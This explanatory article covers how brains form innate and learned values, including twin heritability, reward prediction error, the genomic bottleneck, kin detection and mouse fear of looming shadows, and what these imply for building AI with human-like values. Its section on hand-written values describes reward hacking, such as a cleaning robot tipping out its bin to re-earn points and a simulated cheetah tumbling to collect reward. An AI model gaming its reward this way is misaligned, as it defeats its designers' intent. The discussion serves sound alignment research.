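# Innate and Learned Values in Brains, and What They Imply for Building AI with Human-Like Values

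## What it means for a value to be innate or learned

Values are lasting preferences that lead a person, an animal or a program to choose one kind of thing over another. Some come from evolution and the rest from experience, and scientists have argued over which are which at least since Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace disagreed about whether birds build their nests by instinct. AI researchers have since joined the argument. Some want to build machines that care about roughly what people care about, but they do not know how to write such motives as code, so they study how brains develop them without a programmer.

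A wish can be partly inherited and partly learned. For example, a woman who ate almond cake at a friend's wedding two years ago passes a bakery, smells almonds, remembers the cake and decides to order one for Saturday. Her genes contain no information about that bakery, Saturdays or almond cake, but she would have walked past if she had not found the sugar rewarding at the wedding. To separate the inherited part of her wish from the learned part, we have to settle what "inherited" means, because the usual word for it, "innate", has several meanings.

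### Three meanings of "innate"

The biologist Patrick Bateson counted six meanings of "innate" in 1991. He and the philosopher Matteo Mameli later collected 26 proposed definitions and rejected those that were obscure or that applied to every trait or to none, which left eight, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009). Three meanings matter most for values. "Innate" can describe a trait that is present at birth, one that develops without the experience an animal would need to learn it, or one that natural selection shaped because ancestors who had it left more offspring.

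A trait can be innate in one of these senses and not in another. The 2017 review *Are There Sensitive Periods for Food Acceptance in Infancy?* points out that babies are exposed to flavours in the womb. A newborn's liking for a flavour could therefore already be learned. Beards, by contrast, appear many years after birth, but nobody learns to grow one. Selection and experience can also work together. A young water flea that detects chemical traces of predators in the water grows defensive armour. Natural selection shaped that response, but whether a given flea has armour depends on what it or its mother has encountered.

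Confusion arises when someone shows that a trait is innate in one sense and then assumes it is innate in the others. Paul Griffiths and colleagues gave people descriptions of birdsong and asked whether the song was innate. People tended to agree if the song was unaffected by upbringing, but also if it was only typical of the species and, to a lesser degree, if it was only useful. Joshua Knobe and Richard Samuels put the same questions to scientists and found the same pattern, though their sample was small. Philosophers still dispute whether these properties tend to occur together. Muhammad Ali Khalidi thinks they do, at least in psychology, while Nicholas Shea thinks the biology suggests they don't.

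Here, "innate" means that a trait develops reliably without the experience an animal would need to learn it, whether or not the trait is present at birth. This definition is useful because experimenters can test whether a trait meets it by removing that experience and seeing whether the trait still appears. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, who founded ethology (the Darwinian study of animal behaviour), relied heavily on such deprivation experiments. In the classic version, a songbird grows up without ever hearing its own species sing. If it sings the normal song the following spring, it cannot have copied the song from others.

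The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected in 1953 that people were reading too much into such results. They showed that the bird did not need to hear other birds, but it may still have needed to hear itself, to practise, or to have some other experience that nobody thought to remove. Tinbergen came to agree that an experimenter can only say which part of the environment made no difference. Lorenz kept a weaker claim, that the experiment reveals where the information behind a trait comes from. People develop calluses where their skin rubs, but ostriches hatch with calluses already at the places on their legs that will take the pressure. Lorenz argued that this advance fit to the world must come from the genome.

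Researchers may not raise a child in isolation, so to find out which human values are innate, they study people who have not yet had the experience in question. For the cake example, those people are newborns. The 2025 review *The Regulation of Energy Intake in Infancy* reports that newborns make more of the facial expressions that go with liking, such as smacking the lips, for sugar water than for plain water or anything bitter. The effect is small (three to five percent more such expressions than for water, over the first six months), but it appears before babies could have learned it from any meal. Early diet does not obviously change the preference either. The 2023 review *Sweetness preference and its impact on energy intake and body weight* describes ten intervention studies of early exposure to sweet tastes. Their results were mixed, but seven found no effect on what the children later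 ate.

*Sensory aspects of bitter and sweet tastes during early childhood* describes responses to taste as generally hardwired and responses to smell as almost entirely learned. So the woman at the bakery was born liking sweetness, but she learned to like the smell of almonds.

### Heritability

Much of the genetic evidence on human preferences comes as a heritability figure, and readers commonly take it for a percentage of innateness. It measures something else. The variance of a trait is the average squared distance of individuals from the population's mean, and heritability is the share of that variance that goes with genetic differences:

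heritability = V_G / V_P

where V_G is the variance due to genes and V_P the total variance.

To estimate it in people, researchers compare twins. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins on average half of those that vary, while both kinds share a home. Write A for the genetic share of the variance and C for the share due to the common home. The correlation between identical twins should then be A + C and the correlation between fraternal twins A/2 + C. Subtract one from the other, double the result, and C drops out:

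heritability ≈ 2(r_identical − r_fraternal)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* uses height as an example. If the correlation is 0.95 for identical twins and 0.55 for fraternal twins, heritability is 0.8. The shared home accounts for 0.15 of the variation, and everything else, including measurement error, accounts for 0.05. This calculation assumes that the effects of genes and environments add together. In 1974 the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that they usually do not, because a gene can have different effects in different environments, and most philosophers of biology agree with him.

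Twin data on the liking for sweetness show how the simple formula works in practice. In *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits*, Armitage, Iatridi and colleagues (2025) analysed ratings from 967 British and 468 Finnish twins who had fasted overnight, swilled a strong sugar solution, spat it out and scored how much they liked it. Among the British, identical twins correlated at 0.50 and fraternal twins at 0.21, so the formula gives a heritability of 0.58 and a share of minus 0.08 for the common home. A true share can't be negative, but a negative estimate can arise by chance or because genes act in combination. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explains in an essay also called *Heritability* that identical twins share every combination of genes, while fraternal twins share only about a quarter of the pairs. Armitage and colleagues fitted a model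 with no term for the common home and estimated heritability at 0.48 for the British and 0.30 for the Finns.

They take these numbers to suggest an innate predisposition to like sweetness. The numbers cannot support that, because they are about why some adults like a strong sugar solution more than others do (42 percent of the British twins disliked it). They would be the same whether babies start out loving sugar or indifferent to it. The evidence for an innate liking comes from the newborns.

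Heritability doesn't measure whether a trait is innate. Almost everyone grows two hands without learning to, but most people with fewer lost one in an accident or through a mishap in the womb. Little of the variation in the number of hands is therefore associated with genetic differences, so its heritability is close to zero. Block (1996) makes the same argument about fingers and toes in *How Heritability Misleads about Race*, and also gives an example of a highly heritable trait that isn't innate. When only women wore earrings, wearing them was highly heritable because the difference between wearers and non-wearers went with a difference in chromosomes, even though no gene makes people wear earrings.

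Heritability can also change when nobody's inborn nature has changed. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on innateness gives two examples. In a population of clones, every trait has a heritability of zero because there are no genetic differences. Giving all the children in a community equal schooling raises the heritability of their IQ because it removes a non-genetic source of difference.

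### Reward, learned value and prediction error

If the liking for sweetness is innate and the wish for that particular cake is not, some process must produce the wish from the liking. The most developed account of that process comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains programs by reward.

A drive, or primary reward, is something an animal finds good or bad without having learned to, such as pain, or food when it is hungry. The reward function is the rule that turns the present situation into a reward signal. In a brain, it amounts to the sum of the drives, and it changes with the state of the body, so a fourth slice of cake is less rewarding than the first. Learned value is the value something gains through experience. For example, the smell of a bakery is not food, but it gains value for a person because cake has followed it.

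Learning of this kind depends on the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. The usual formula also counts the prospects that have just opened up:

error = reward + γ·V(next) − V(now)

V(now) and V(next) are the values learned so far for the present situation and the one that follows. γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. After each step, the learner multiplies the error by a fixed fraction, the learning rate, and adds the result to V(now).

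Suppose a light comes on just before a reward worth 10, and the learning rate is 0.5. No other reward follows, so V(next) is 0.

| Pairing of light and reward | Value expected | Reward | Error | Value afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Second | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Third | 7.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 8.75 |

The expected value rises from 0 to 5 to 7.5 and approaches 10 as the errors shrink. If the reward then stops, the error becomes negative and the value falls.

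The term γ·V(next) lets value spread to earlier events. Suppose that after the second pairing, a bell starts ringing before the light. No reward arrives between the bell and the light, but the light is already worth 7.5. With γ at 0.9, the error at that step is 0 + 0.9 × 7.5 − 0 = 6.75, and the bell acquires a value of about 3.4 even though no reward has ever immediately followed it. Through a chain of such steps, value can spread from sugar on the tongue back to a smell in the street, and from there to a phone call placing an order.

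Dopamine neurons, cells in the midbrain that release dopamine into the striatum and parts of the cortex, behave very like this error term. In the 1990s the physiologist Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from these neurons while monkeys learned that a cue meant juice. At first the cells fired a burst when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys knew the cue, the burst came at the cue instead of the juice. When the experimenters withheld expected juice, firing dropped below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due. Many neuroscientists therefore regard these bursts and dips as a teaching signal that adjusts learned values, though dopamine also has other roles, such as in movement.

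### The parts of the brain involved

Six structures come up again and again in research on innate and learned values.

| Structure | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Cortex | The folded outer sheet of the brain. It holds most of what a person knows about the world, including what a bakery is, and it makes plans. |
| Striatum | A region deep under the cortex that receives much of the dopamine. It helps to select actions according to the value they have acquired. |
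| Amygdala | A small structure in each temporal lobe. It learns which sights, sounds and places foretell harm or reward, and sets off bodily reactions such as a racing heart. |
| Hypothalamus | A region at the base of the brain. It tracks the body's energy, salt and temperature, and contains cell groups that govern hunger, thirst, aggression, mating and care of the young. |
| Brainstem | The stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord. It controls breathing and many reflexes, receives taste signals from the tongue, and contains the dopamine neurons in its upper part, the midbrain. |
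| Superior colliculus | A structure on the roof of the midbrain. It processes vision separately from the visual cortex, turns the eyes and head, and can trigger inborn reactions to what it detects. |

The taste of cake reaches the brainstem before it reaches the cortex. Circuits in the brainstem can respond to sweetness even in someone who has no idea what cake is, while recognising the taste as almond cake from a particular bakery depends on the cortex. Byrnes generalises this division in his *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, arguing that the cortex learns nearly everything from scratch and that every human desire, including the desire for justice, derives from a reward function centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. Many evolutionary psychologists disagree about the cortex, which they think has specialised innate mechanisms of its own.

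### Why values are hard to write by hand

Programmers who train an AI system by reinforcement learning have to supply the reward function themselves. An engineer who wants a clean floor might give a robot one point for every crumb it picks up. The robot earns 40 points for clearing 40 crumbs, and if it tips out its bin and picks them up again, its total rises to 80. By the formula above, tipping out the bin takes on a high learned value because it leads to more points. Researchers call it reward hacking when a program scores well on the reward function without doing what its designer wanted.

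*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) explains why writing a better rule tends to fail as well. Even someone choosing a household product weighs its price, safety, looks, reliability and much else. A programmer who listed 24 such criteria would still need a score and a weight for each, and the criteria might not combine by simple addition. Most criteria never reach the list, because people apply them without noticing. King Midas, for example, asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and did not think to exclude his food. Social scientists know the same difficulty as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target, as when teachers drill pupils for the test.

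Heylighen concludes that nobody could write a complete specification for an open-ended world. He may be right, but an incomplete rule can still be good enough in practice. Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to write a good enough rule, at least for a future AI that learns the way a brain does, and he doubts that more careful drafting will help. Designers want a program to find solutions they would not have thought of, and those can include loopholes in the rule.

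The human reward function has loopholes too. Sweetness was a good sign of energy for most of human history, but a diet drink now provides the taste with almost none of the energy. Even so, most people grow up caring to some extent about others without a written list of criteria, which is why designers have started to look for other sources of good motives than such lists.

Some propose working out which innate circuits make people kind and building the equivalent into an AI's reward function. Shard theory suggests that simple rewards, in the right surroundings, can produce humane values that no one specified. Others would use selection among simulated creatures to find reward functions that lead to cooperation or care. Developers of language models get much of what they need from human text, which contains people's values as well as their knowledge. Heylighen considers this approach largely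 sound for language models. Byrnes grants that it gets them to follow instructions more or less sensibly, but he attributes this to imitation learning and does not expect it to work for a machine that learns from reward as a brain does.

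## How much of a brain a genome can specify

Anyone who hopes to copy people's inborn motives into a machine needs some idea of how much of a brain can be inborn. The size of the genome sets one limit. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) estimated this limit by comparing the information in human DNA with the information needed to list every connection in a human brain.

### Counting the bits

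The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, so it carries two bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question):

3 × 10^9 × 2 = 6 × 10^9 bits, or about 0.75 gigabytes

Zador rounds this up to one gigabyte, the size of an hour or so of streaming video.

A human brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with at least 10^3 connections, or synapses. To record where one connection goes, a list has to pick out one neuron among 10^11, which takes log2(10^11) ≈ 37 bits. For the whole brain:

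10^11 × 10^3 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

The list of connections is about 600,000 times too long for the genome. Zador puts the shortfall at "at least six orders of magnitude", a factor of a million, which is slightly more than his figures support. But those figures understate the shortfall, because the list leaves out the strength of each connection and the genome must also specify the rest of the body.

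The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* has more than enough capacity to specify the worm's wiring. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and the wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain. A table showing which neurons connect to which has 302 × 302 entries of one bit each, or about 91,000 bits. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) gives the genome's capacity as up to 2 × 10^8 bits, enough for about 2,000 copies of the table.

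Zador thinks the genome encodes most animal behaviour, because animals become competent too early for learning to explain it. A colt walks within hours of birth, and a spider is born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different shapes, and pups raised by a foster mother of the other species still dig like their biological parents. He also argues that if two species end up equally capable, but one starts life at 98 percent of adult performance and the other needs a month to climb from 50 percent, the first will outcompete the second. Learning is an advantage when it leads to better performance in the end. A fruit-eating animal might be born with a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

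Zador suggests that a small genome can produce rich behaviour because genes encode rules for wiring. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" takes one line and wires a grid of any size. His calculation therefore shows that the genome cannot list every connection, but it leaves open how much behaviour a gigabyte of rules could build in. He also suspects that the tight limit helps, because a short set of rules has room only for what is generally useful. A larger genome was possible, since the marbled lungfish has one more than 40 times the size of ours.

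### The genomic bottleneck experiment

Shuvaev, Zador and two colleagues then tested whether a short set of rules can produce a network that is already good at a task. They used two artificial neural networks. The large one does the task, and what it can do depends on its weights, the strengths of the connections between its neurons. The small one represents the genome and generates those weights. Each neuron in the large network has a label made of ones and zeros, loosely modelled on the molecular tags on real neurons. The small network takes the labels of two neurons as input and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair generates all the large network's weights.

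Shuvaev and colleagues trained the pair in rounds. In each round, they briefly trained the large network on its task, trained the small network to reproduce the resulting weights, and then replaced the large network's weights with the small one's approximation. After 500 rounds, they measured how well a freshly generated large network did before any further training.

| Task | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after ordinary full training |
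| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would give 10 percent on each task. In the first row, 1,973 numbers replace 636,010. When the experimenters shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance, so the small network had captured the arrangement of the weights as well as their typical sizes. On the video game BeamRider, a generated network played almost as well as a fully trained one even at about 3,500-fold compression.

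Shuvaev and colleagues also hoped that compression would keep what is useful for other tasks, but a network generated for digits learned to sort pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than one starting from random weights. Transfer from photographs to pictures of house numbers worked better. The generated weights gave as much of a head start as a copy of all the trained weights, although they came from 92 times fewer numbers. When only the first layer was transferred, which picks up simple visual features, the generated version reached 50 percent accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, against 4.8 for a direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers slowed learning, presumably because those layers were specific to the old categories.

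In one result relevant to reward hacking, a simulated cheetah rewarded for running forward often learned to tumble on its head or slide on its back, which earned about as much reward. Cheetahs with generated weights ran normally and adapted faster when the experimenters raised gravity by half. The compression was only 4.9-fold, so this result is weak evidence about anything as compact as a genome.

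Even the best of these compression ratios is far below 600,000. Shuvaev and colleagues note that the smallest workable "genome" in their scheme grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so bigger networks might compress much further, but they did not try anything near the size of a brain. They also concede that their training method is biologically unrealistic, because the small network learned from the trained weights of the large one, whereas nothing a mouse learns gets written back into its genes. Their work therefore shows that compact rules for a skilled network can exist, but not whether natural selection could find them.

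### Which parts of the brain learn from scratch

Zador writes about the brain as a whole. Byrnes (2026), in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, objects that Zador never considers whether the cortex and the brainstem might differ greatly when it comes to learning. Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The Learning Subsystem makes up over 90 percent of the brain's volume and consists of the cortex and striatum (about 80 percent), the cerebellum (about 10 percent), and smaller structures such as the amygdala. He holds that these parts learn from scratch, meaning that their outputs are useless to the animal at first and become useful only through experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth.

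Learning from scratch is compatible with much inborn structure. In Byrnes's account, the genes still specify the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and how fast each region learns. The Steering Subsystem can also change with experience, but only in small ways. For example, a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive as it wins more fights. This is closer to a counter than to a memory, since it may need only one adjustable number, while the cortex has billions or trillions.

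The two parts interact mainly through reward. Byrnes's *Two subsystems* (2026) gives an example that he calls oversimplified: a squirrel's cortex and a person's run roughly similar learning algorithms, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the person's rewards social status. On this view, Zador's shortfall is no longer a puzzle, because the genome does not have to wire up most of the brain in detail.

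Byrnes's evidence is mostly indirect. Some of it comes from the cortex, where the areas for vision, hearing, language and planning have much the same structure, and even the six-layered and three-layered kinds blend gradually into each other. If one kind of circuit can do all these jobs, the most natural explanation is that it learned them from different inputs. Neuroscientists disagree about how uniform the cortex is. Byrnes accepts that it has about 180 distinguishable areas, but he attributes their differences to different settings of a single algorithm.

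He also points to the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. A genome of under a gigabyte could hardly specify each cell's inputs, and in fruit flies the wiring of comparable cells differs even between genetically identical individuals. If the mixing is partly random, any circuit that receives the mixed signals has to learn what they mean.

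According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution had filled those regions with special-purpose circuits and given the cortex a more generic design, though a count of cell types doesn't measure how much behaviour is innate.

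Newborns should provide a more direct test, because Byrnes's theory implies that anything useful a baby does without learning must come from outside the cortex. Blumberg and Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. Evidence from infants is hard to interpret, though. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns really imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, since they also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. By three months, a baby has also had about four million waking seconds in which to learn, so what it does may not be innate.

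Evolutionary psychologists including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker reject the division. Other researchers speak of "evolutionary pretraining", meaning that the cortex starts life as a partly trained network. The bottleneck experiment gives their view a little support. If 1,973 numbers can set up a network of 636,010 numbers that immediately reads digits, the genome's small size does not by itself prove that the cortex starts out useless. Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from having assumed the hypothesis for years and found that it kept yielding good explanations. That is a reason to take the hypothesis seriously, but it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

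The division also resembles the "triune brain", a discarded theory that Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularised in the 1960s and 1970s. It held that a reptilian core evolved first, an emotional "limbic system" grew around it, and the neocortex arrived last as the seat of intelligence. Biologists discarded the theory because the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all three layers. Byrnes admits the resemblance but rejects this evolutionary sequence. He thinks both of his subsystems existed in simple form half a billion years ago and have expanded since. Fruit flies seem to have a similar arrangement, with smell signals going both to a learning centre and to a separate region that he likens to the Steering Subsystem.

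This answers the objection that his account gets evolutionary history wrong, but it doesn't show that he has drawn the border in the right place. He has already moved it once. He originally assigned the pallidum to the Learning Subsystem, but now thinks it belongs at least partly with the brainstem.

### Concepts without a fixed address

If Byrnes is right, the genome also faces a limit unrelated to its size. An inborn reaction needs a trigger. A growing nerve fibre can reach the eye or the taste nerve because these are in the same place in everybody, but the brain forms concepts such as "debt" or "scientist" only later, in neurons that nobody could identify beforehand. Byrnes thinks this is why the Steering Subsystem needs its own senses. For a mouse to flee from an expanding dark shape without having learned to, it needs a detector for that shape in the superior colliculus, because no gene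 can specify which cells of the visual cortex will come to represent the shape, or whether any will.

Asterisk gives the human example of someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist he admires and feels ashamed. On Byrnes's theory, the bad feeling comes largely from the Steering Subsystem, which has no representation of scientists or of admiration. Explaining how fixed inborn circuits can respond to concepts that a brain forms only later is one form of the "symbol grounding problem", the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's name for the question of how abstract symbols connect to things in the world. Byrnes's solution relies on what he calls Thought Assessors, hypothetical circuits that learn to predict an inborn reaction from the thoughts that precede it.

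Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that the genome cannot specify a circuit that fires whenever a person thinks about death and then produces fear. He compares the genome to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI has no concept of a tree before training, and afterward the concept is somewhere among millions of weights, so the engineer cannot write code in advance that refers to it. For the same reason, Turner argues, the genome cannot specify a circuit that detects thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner or another person's higher status. If nearly everyone fears death, then on his view the fear must have an indirect source. People might, for instance, work out that dying would prevent everything else they want.

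Concepts may reliably end up in the same place relative to one another, in which case a gene could specify that place. Turner replies that people blind from birth have brains with a markedly different layout, yet they care about others as much as anyone does. His argument requires only that the concept's location be unpredictable, so it could hold even if the cortex does not learn from scratch.

Critics have answered that the genome might not need to specify where in the brain a concept is stored. It could encode a few rough examples or cues and, once the brain has formed its concepts, attach the reaction to whichever neurons respond most strongly to those cues. For "tree", a few crude images might be enough. For "death", the cues could be that it follows grave illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves other creatures unable to act. The cues only have to distinguish death from the other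 concepts in the same brain, not define it. The proposal fits the fact that small children, whose concepts are still forming, walk into danger without apparent fear.

Turner accepted that such a mechanism is possible but gave it only a few percent chance of explaining much about human minds. "Grave illness" and "unable to act" are learned concepts too, so each would need its own cues. The proposal is much more plausible when the cues are sights, sounds or smells that reach the brain by fixed routes, or at least simple facts about who is nearby.

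### How people recognise siblings

Siblings are a good test because "sibling" is an abstract concept and natural selection would have strongly favored attaching feelings to it. Helping a sibling helps copies of one's own genes, while having children with a sibling raises the children's risk of genetic disease. But people cannot see relatedness directly. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides argue in *The architecture of human kin detection* (2007) that a child could not learn from experience which signs indicate it, because checking a sign would require already knowing who is related. They conclude that knowledge of which signs to use must be inborn.

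Some animals recognize kin by smell or appearance. Related rodents treat each other differently from unrelated ones even if they grew up apart, according to *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* (2020). The anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed in 1891 that growing up together dulls sexual attraction between people. Later studies supported him, finding that unrelated children raised together married each other less often or, when they did marry, had fewer children and more divorces.

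Lieberman and colleagues proposed that the brain uses two cues to detect siblings. An older child sees its mother caring for a newborn, who in our ancestors' world was almost always a sibling. A younger child never saw its older sibling as a newborn, so it has to rely on how long the two have lived together. The brain would combine these cues into a "kinship index", an estimate of relatedness for each familiar person, which would govern both generosity and sexual aversion toward that person.

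Over 600 people, mostly students, answered questionnaires. To measure altruism, the researchers added the number of favours a person had done for a sibling in the past month to a rating of willingness to donate a kidney. They also asked how disgusting sexual contact with the sibling would be, and how wrong incest is between siblings the participant doesn't know. The table shows how each measure correlates with years of living together. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no linear relation.

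| Answer | Newborn cue absent | Newborn cue present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altruism towards the sibling | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust, ranked among other acts | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust, rated on a scale (men only) | 0.24 | −0.18 |

People who had received the newborn cue were highly altruistic however long they had lived with their sibling, but people without it reached the same level only after roughly 14 to 18 years of shared residence. Two unrelated feelings followed this pattern, so Lieberman and colleagues infer that a single index underlies both.

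They also found evidence against another explanation, that children who live together longer come from more stable or more traditional families. Years spent with a sibling of the same sex had no relation to views on incest (a correlation of −0.01, among 30 people), and years with a sibling of the opposite sex did not go with stricter views on crimes such as robbery. Beliefs about relatedness did not explain the results either. Even when people thought a sibling was a step-sibling or adopted, more years together went with more altruism and more aversion.

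The evidence for the newborn cue is the weaker of the two. The researchers did not observe any mothers nursing. They counted the cue as present if a person had lived with the sibling since the sibling's birth and was certain that they had the same biological mother, so the measure includes a belief about kinship. They report that these two conditions together predicted altruism better than either did alone. But only 26 of the 128 younger siblings in that analysis lacked the cue, and the whole study is correlational.

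In a later survey of behaviour, *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest* (Babchishin, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), 13 percent of 1,863 adults reported some sexual contact with a sibling. Those who had lived in close proximity to the sibling had lower odds of such contact, but the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors, including disgust and sexual interest in the sibling. Proximity is supposed to work through those feelings, so the disappearance is only weak evidence against Westermarck's theory. The newborn cue did not predict behaviour even before the controls, or among older siblings alone. Still, the respondents mostly gave curiosity and games as their reasons, so the survey may be a poor test of a theory about adult attraction.

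Shared residence therefore has decent support as a stand-in for "sibling", and it produces the expected error of making unrelated housemates sexually averse to each other. It only partly solves the address problem, because a kinship index has to be attached to a particular person. A child can only add up the years spent with her brother if her brain can tell that he is the same person from day to day. She recognises him by his face and voice, which she had to learn.

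## Fear of looming shadows and of snakes

An inborn circuit could recognise a diving hawk more easily than a brother. Any diving hawk looks to a mouse like a dark shape overhead that grows within a fraction of a second, and the mouse can react to that shape without knowing what a hawk is. Snakes have no equally simple visual cue. Monkeys that grow up without snakes show little fear of them, but they learn it quickly by watching other monkeys.

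### Mice under an expanding disc

In *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, Yilmaz and Meister (2013) put laboratory mice one at a time into a box with a computer monitor as its ceiling and a small opaque nest in one corner. Each mouse had ten minutes to get used to the box under a plain grey screen. When it next walked into the middle of the floor, a black disc appeared overhead and grew in a quarter of a second from 2 to 20 degrees of visual angle, roughly from the width of a thumb to the span of an open hand, both at arm's length. The disc stayed at that size for another quarter of a second, and appeared 15 times in all, with half-second pauses in between.

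Most of the mice ran for the nest, and the others froze, often until the display ended. Three of the ten started running within 250 milliseconds, before the disc reached its full size. They did this the first time they saw the disc, so they cannot have learned the reaction from an earlier attack.

The reaction depends on fairly specific features of the display. A white disc growing on a grey background did not make any mouse run within a second. Neither did a disc of constant size that darkened by a matching amount, nor a shrinking white disc, which has dark edges that move inwards. The black disc had no effect when it appeared below the floor. A disc that grew at a tenth of the most effective speed did not work either. Yilmaz and Meister suspect a dedicated circuit in the retina, but say the selectivity could arise further along the visual pathway.

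How often mice run also depends on where the threat appears. In *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse*, Solomon, Janbon and colleagues (2023) showed one group of ten mice a growing disc and another group a small disc that slid slowly across the screen. Each disc appeared sometimes overhead and sometimes on a side wall.

| Display | Trials with an escape | Trials with freezing |
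| --- | --- | --- |
| Growing disc, overhead | 75% | 11% |
| Growing disc, at the side | 53% | 46% |
| Small sliding disc, overhead | 19% | 56% |
| Small sliding disc, near the floor | 5% | 49% |

When mice fled the growing disc, they started after a median of 0.45 seconds if it was overhead and 1.79 seconds if it was at the side. The small disc near the floor attracted them. They approached the screen in 80 percent of those trials, compared with 50 percent of comparable moments with no display. Mice hunt crickets, so a small object moving slowly along the ground could be food, while the same object in the sky could be a hawk.

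Mice do not show the escape reaction as soon as they can see. *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice* describes tests on mice aged 16 days, a few days after their eyes open. Eleven of the twelve did not run from the disc, although four froze. The reaction can still be innate by the definition used here, just as beards are innate even though they appear long after birth. But Lehrman's warning about deprivation experiments also applies. An adult mouse in these tests has never met a hawk, but it has had weeks of ordinary visual experience, and its escape circuit may need that experience in order to develop.

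Living conditions also affect how mice respond. Yilmaz and Meister's laboratory moved during the study. The mice housed at Harvard always fled, while those housed at Caltech sometimes froze instead.

### From the eye to the escape

The pathway behind the reaction is short. Fibres from the retina run to the superior colliculus, where cells connect directly to the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region that starts the escape, according to the review *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour*. The more threatening the display, the more active the colliculus becomes, and the mouse runs when this activity pushes cells in the upper part of the periaqueductal gray past a threshold. According to *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape* (Stempel, Evans and colleagues, 2024), excitatory cells in that upper part determine whether the mouse starts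 to run and how vigorously, and inhibitory cells that fire all the time help control the excitatory cells.

Mice can escape without help from the visual cortex. In *Overwriting an instinct*, Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025) used mice with a genetic change that let blue light switch off chosen areas of the cortex. When they switched off a group of higher visual areas, which process output from the primary visual cortex, mice seeing the disc for the first time fled as usual.

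In this case, then, a mouse inherits a detector, a reaction and the connection between them, as Byrnes's theory requires. Another result fits the theory less well. *Subcortico-amygdala pathway processes innate and learned threats* (Khalil, Faress and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments on mice in an arena with no shelter, where they mostly freeze under the disc. Silencing the main input region of the amygdala, or destroying the cells in the thalamus (a relay station for the senses) that feed it, made the mice freeze much less. The same treatments also weakened a learned fear of a tone that had come before electric shocks to the feet.

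Byrnes places the amygdala among the parts that learn from scratch, so it should not be necessary for a reaction that works at first sight. He could answer that silencing the amygdala removes some background signal the brainstem relies on. But Khalil and colleagues also recorded the fibres that carry signals from the thalamus to the amygdala, and these became active when the black disc appeared but not when a white one did. The amygdala therefore seems to take part in the inborn reaction, so either the border between Byrnes's two subsystems runs through it or the division is less sharp than he suggests. The inborn and learned fears do differ chemically, since propranolol, a drug that blocks some effects of adrenaline and noradrenaline, weakened the reaction to the disc but not the learned fear of the tone.

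Fear of heights is another inborn visual fear, but it uses a different brain circuit. In *A non-image-forming visual circuit mediates the innate fear of heights* (2024), Shang, Xie and colleagues placed mice on a small open platform 30 centimetres up. The mice stretched towards the edge, looked over, drew back and trembled. Walls around the platform stopped the trembling, even when they were transparent, and in the dark the height of the platform made no difference. Mice still showed the fear after damage to their organs of balance, or without the primary visual cortex's contribution. The fear depends on cells that connect the ventral lateral geniculate nucleus (vLGN), a small visual structure deep in the brain, to the periaqueductal gray. Silencing the superior colliculus, which fear of the disc depends on, made the fear of heights worse. The mice were also more frightened on a second visit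 to the platform than on the first, even 30 days later.

### Two species with different thresholds

If genes build the escape circuit, natural selection should be able to adjust it. This can be tested in two closely related species of deer mice, *Peromyscus maniculatus*, which lives in dense prairie vegetation, and *P. polionotus*, which lives in open fields. In *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice*, Baier, Reinhard and colleagues (2025) showed expanding discs of different contrast to laboratory-bred mice of both species that had never experienced their natural habitats. The table gives the number of mice that ran.

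| Contrast of the disc | Prairie species | Open-field species |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32% | 10 of 27 | 12 of 41 |
| 72% | 24 of 25 | 6 of 28 |
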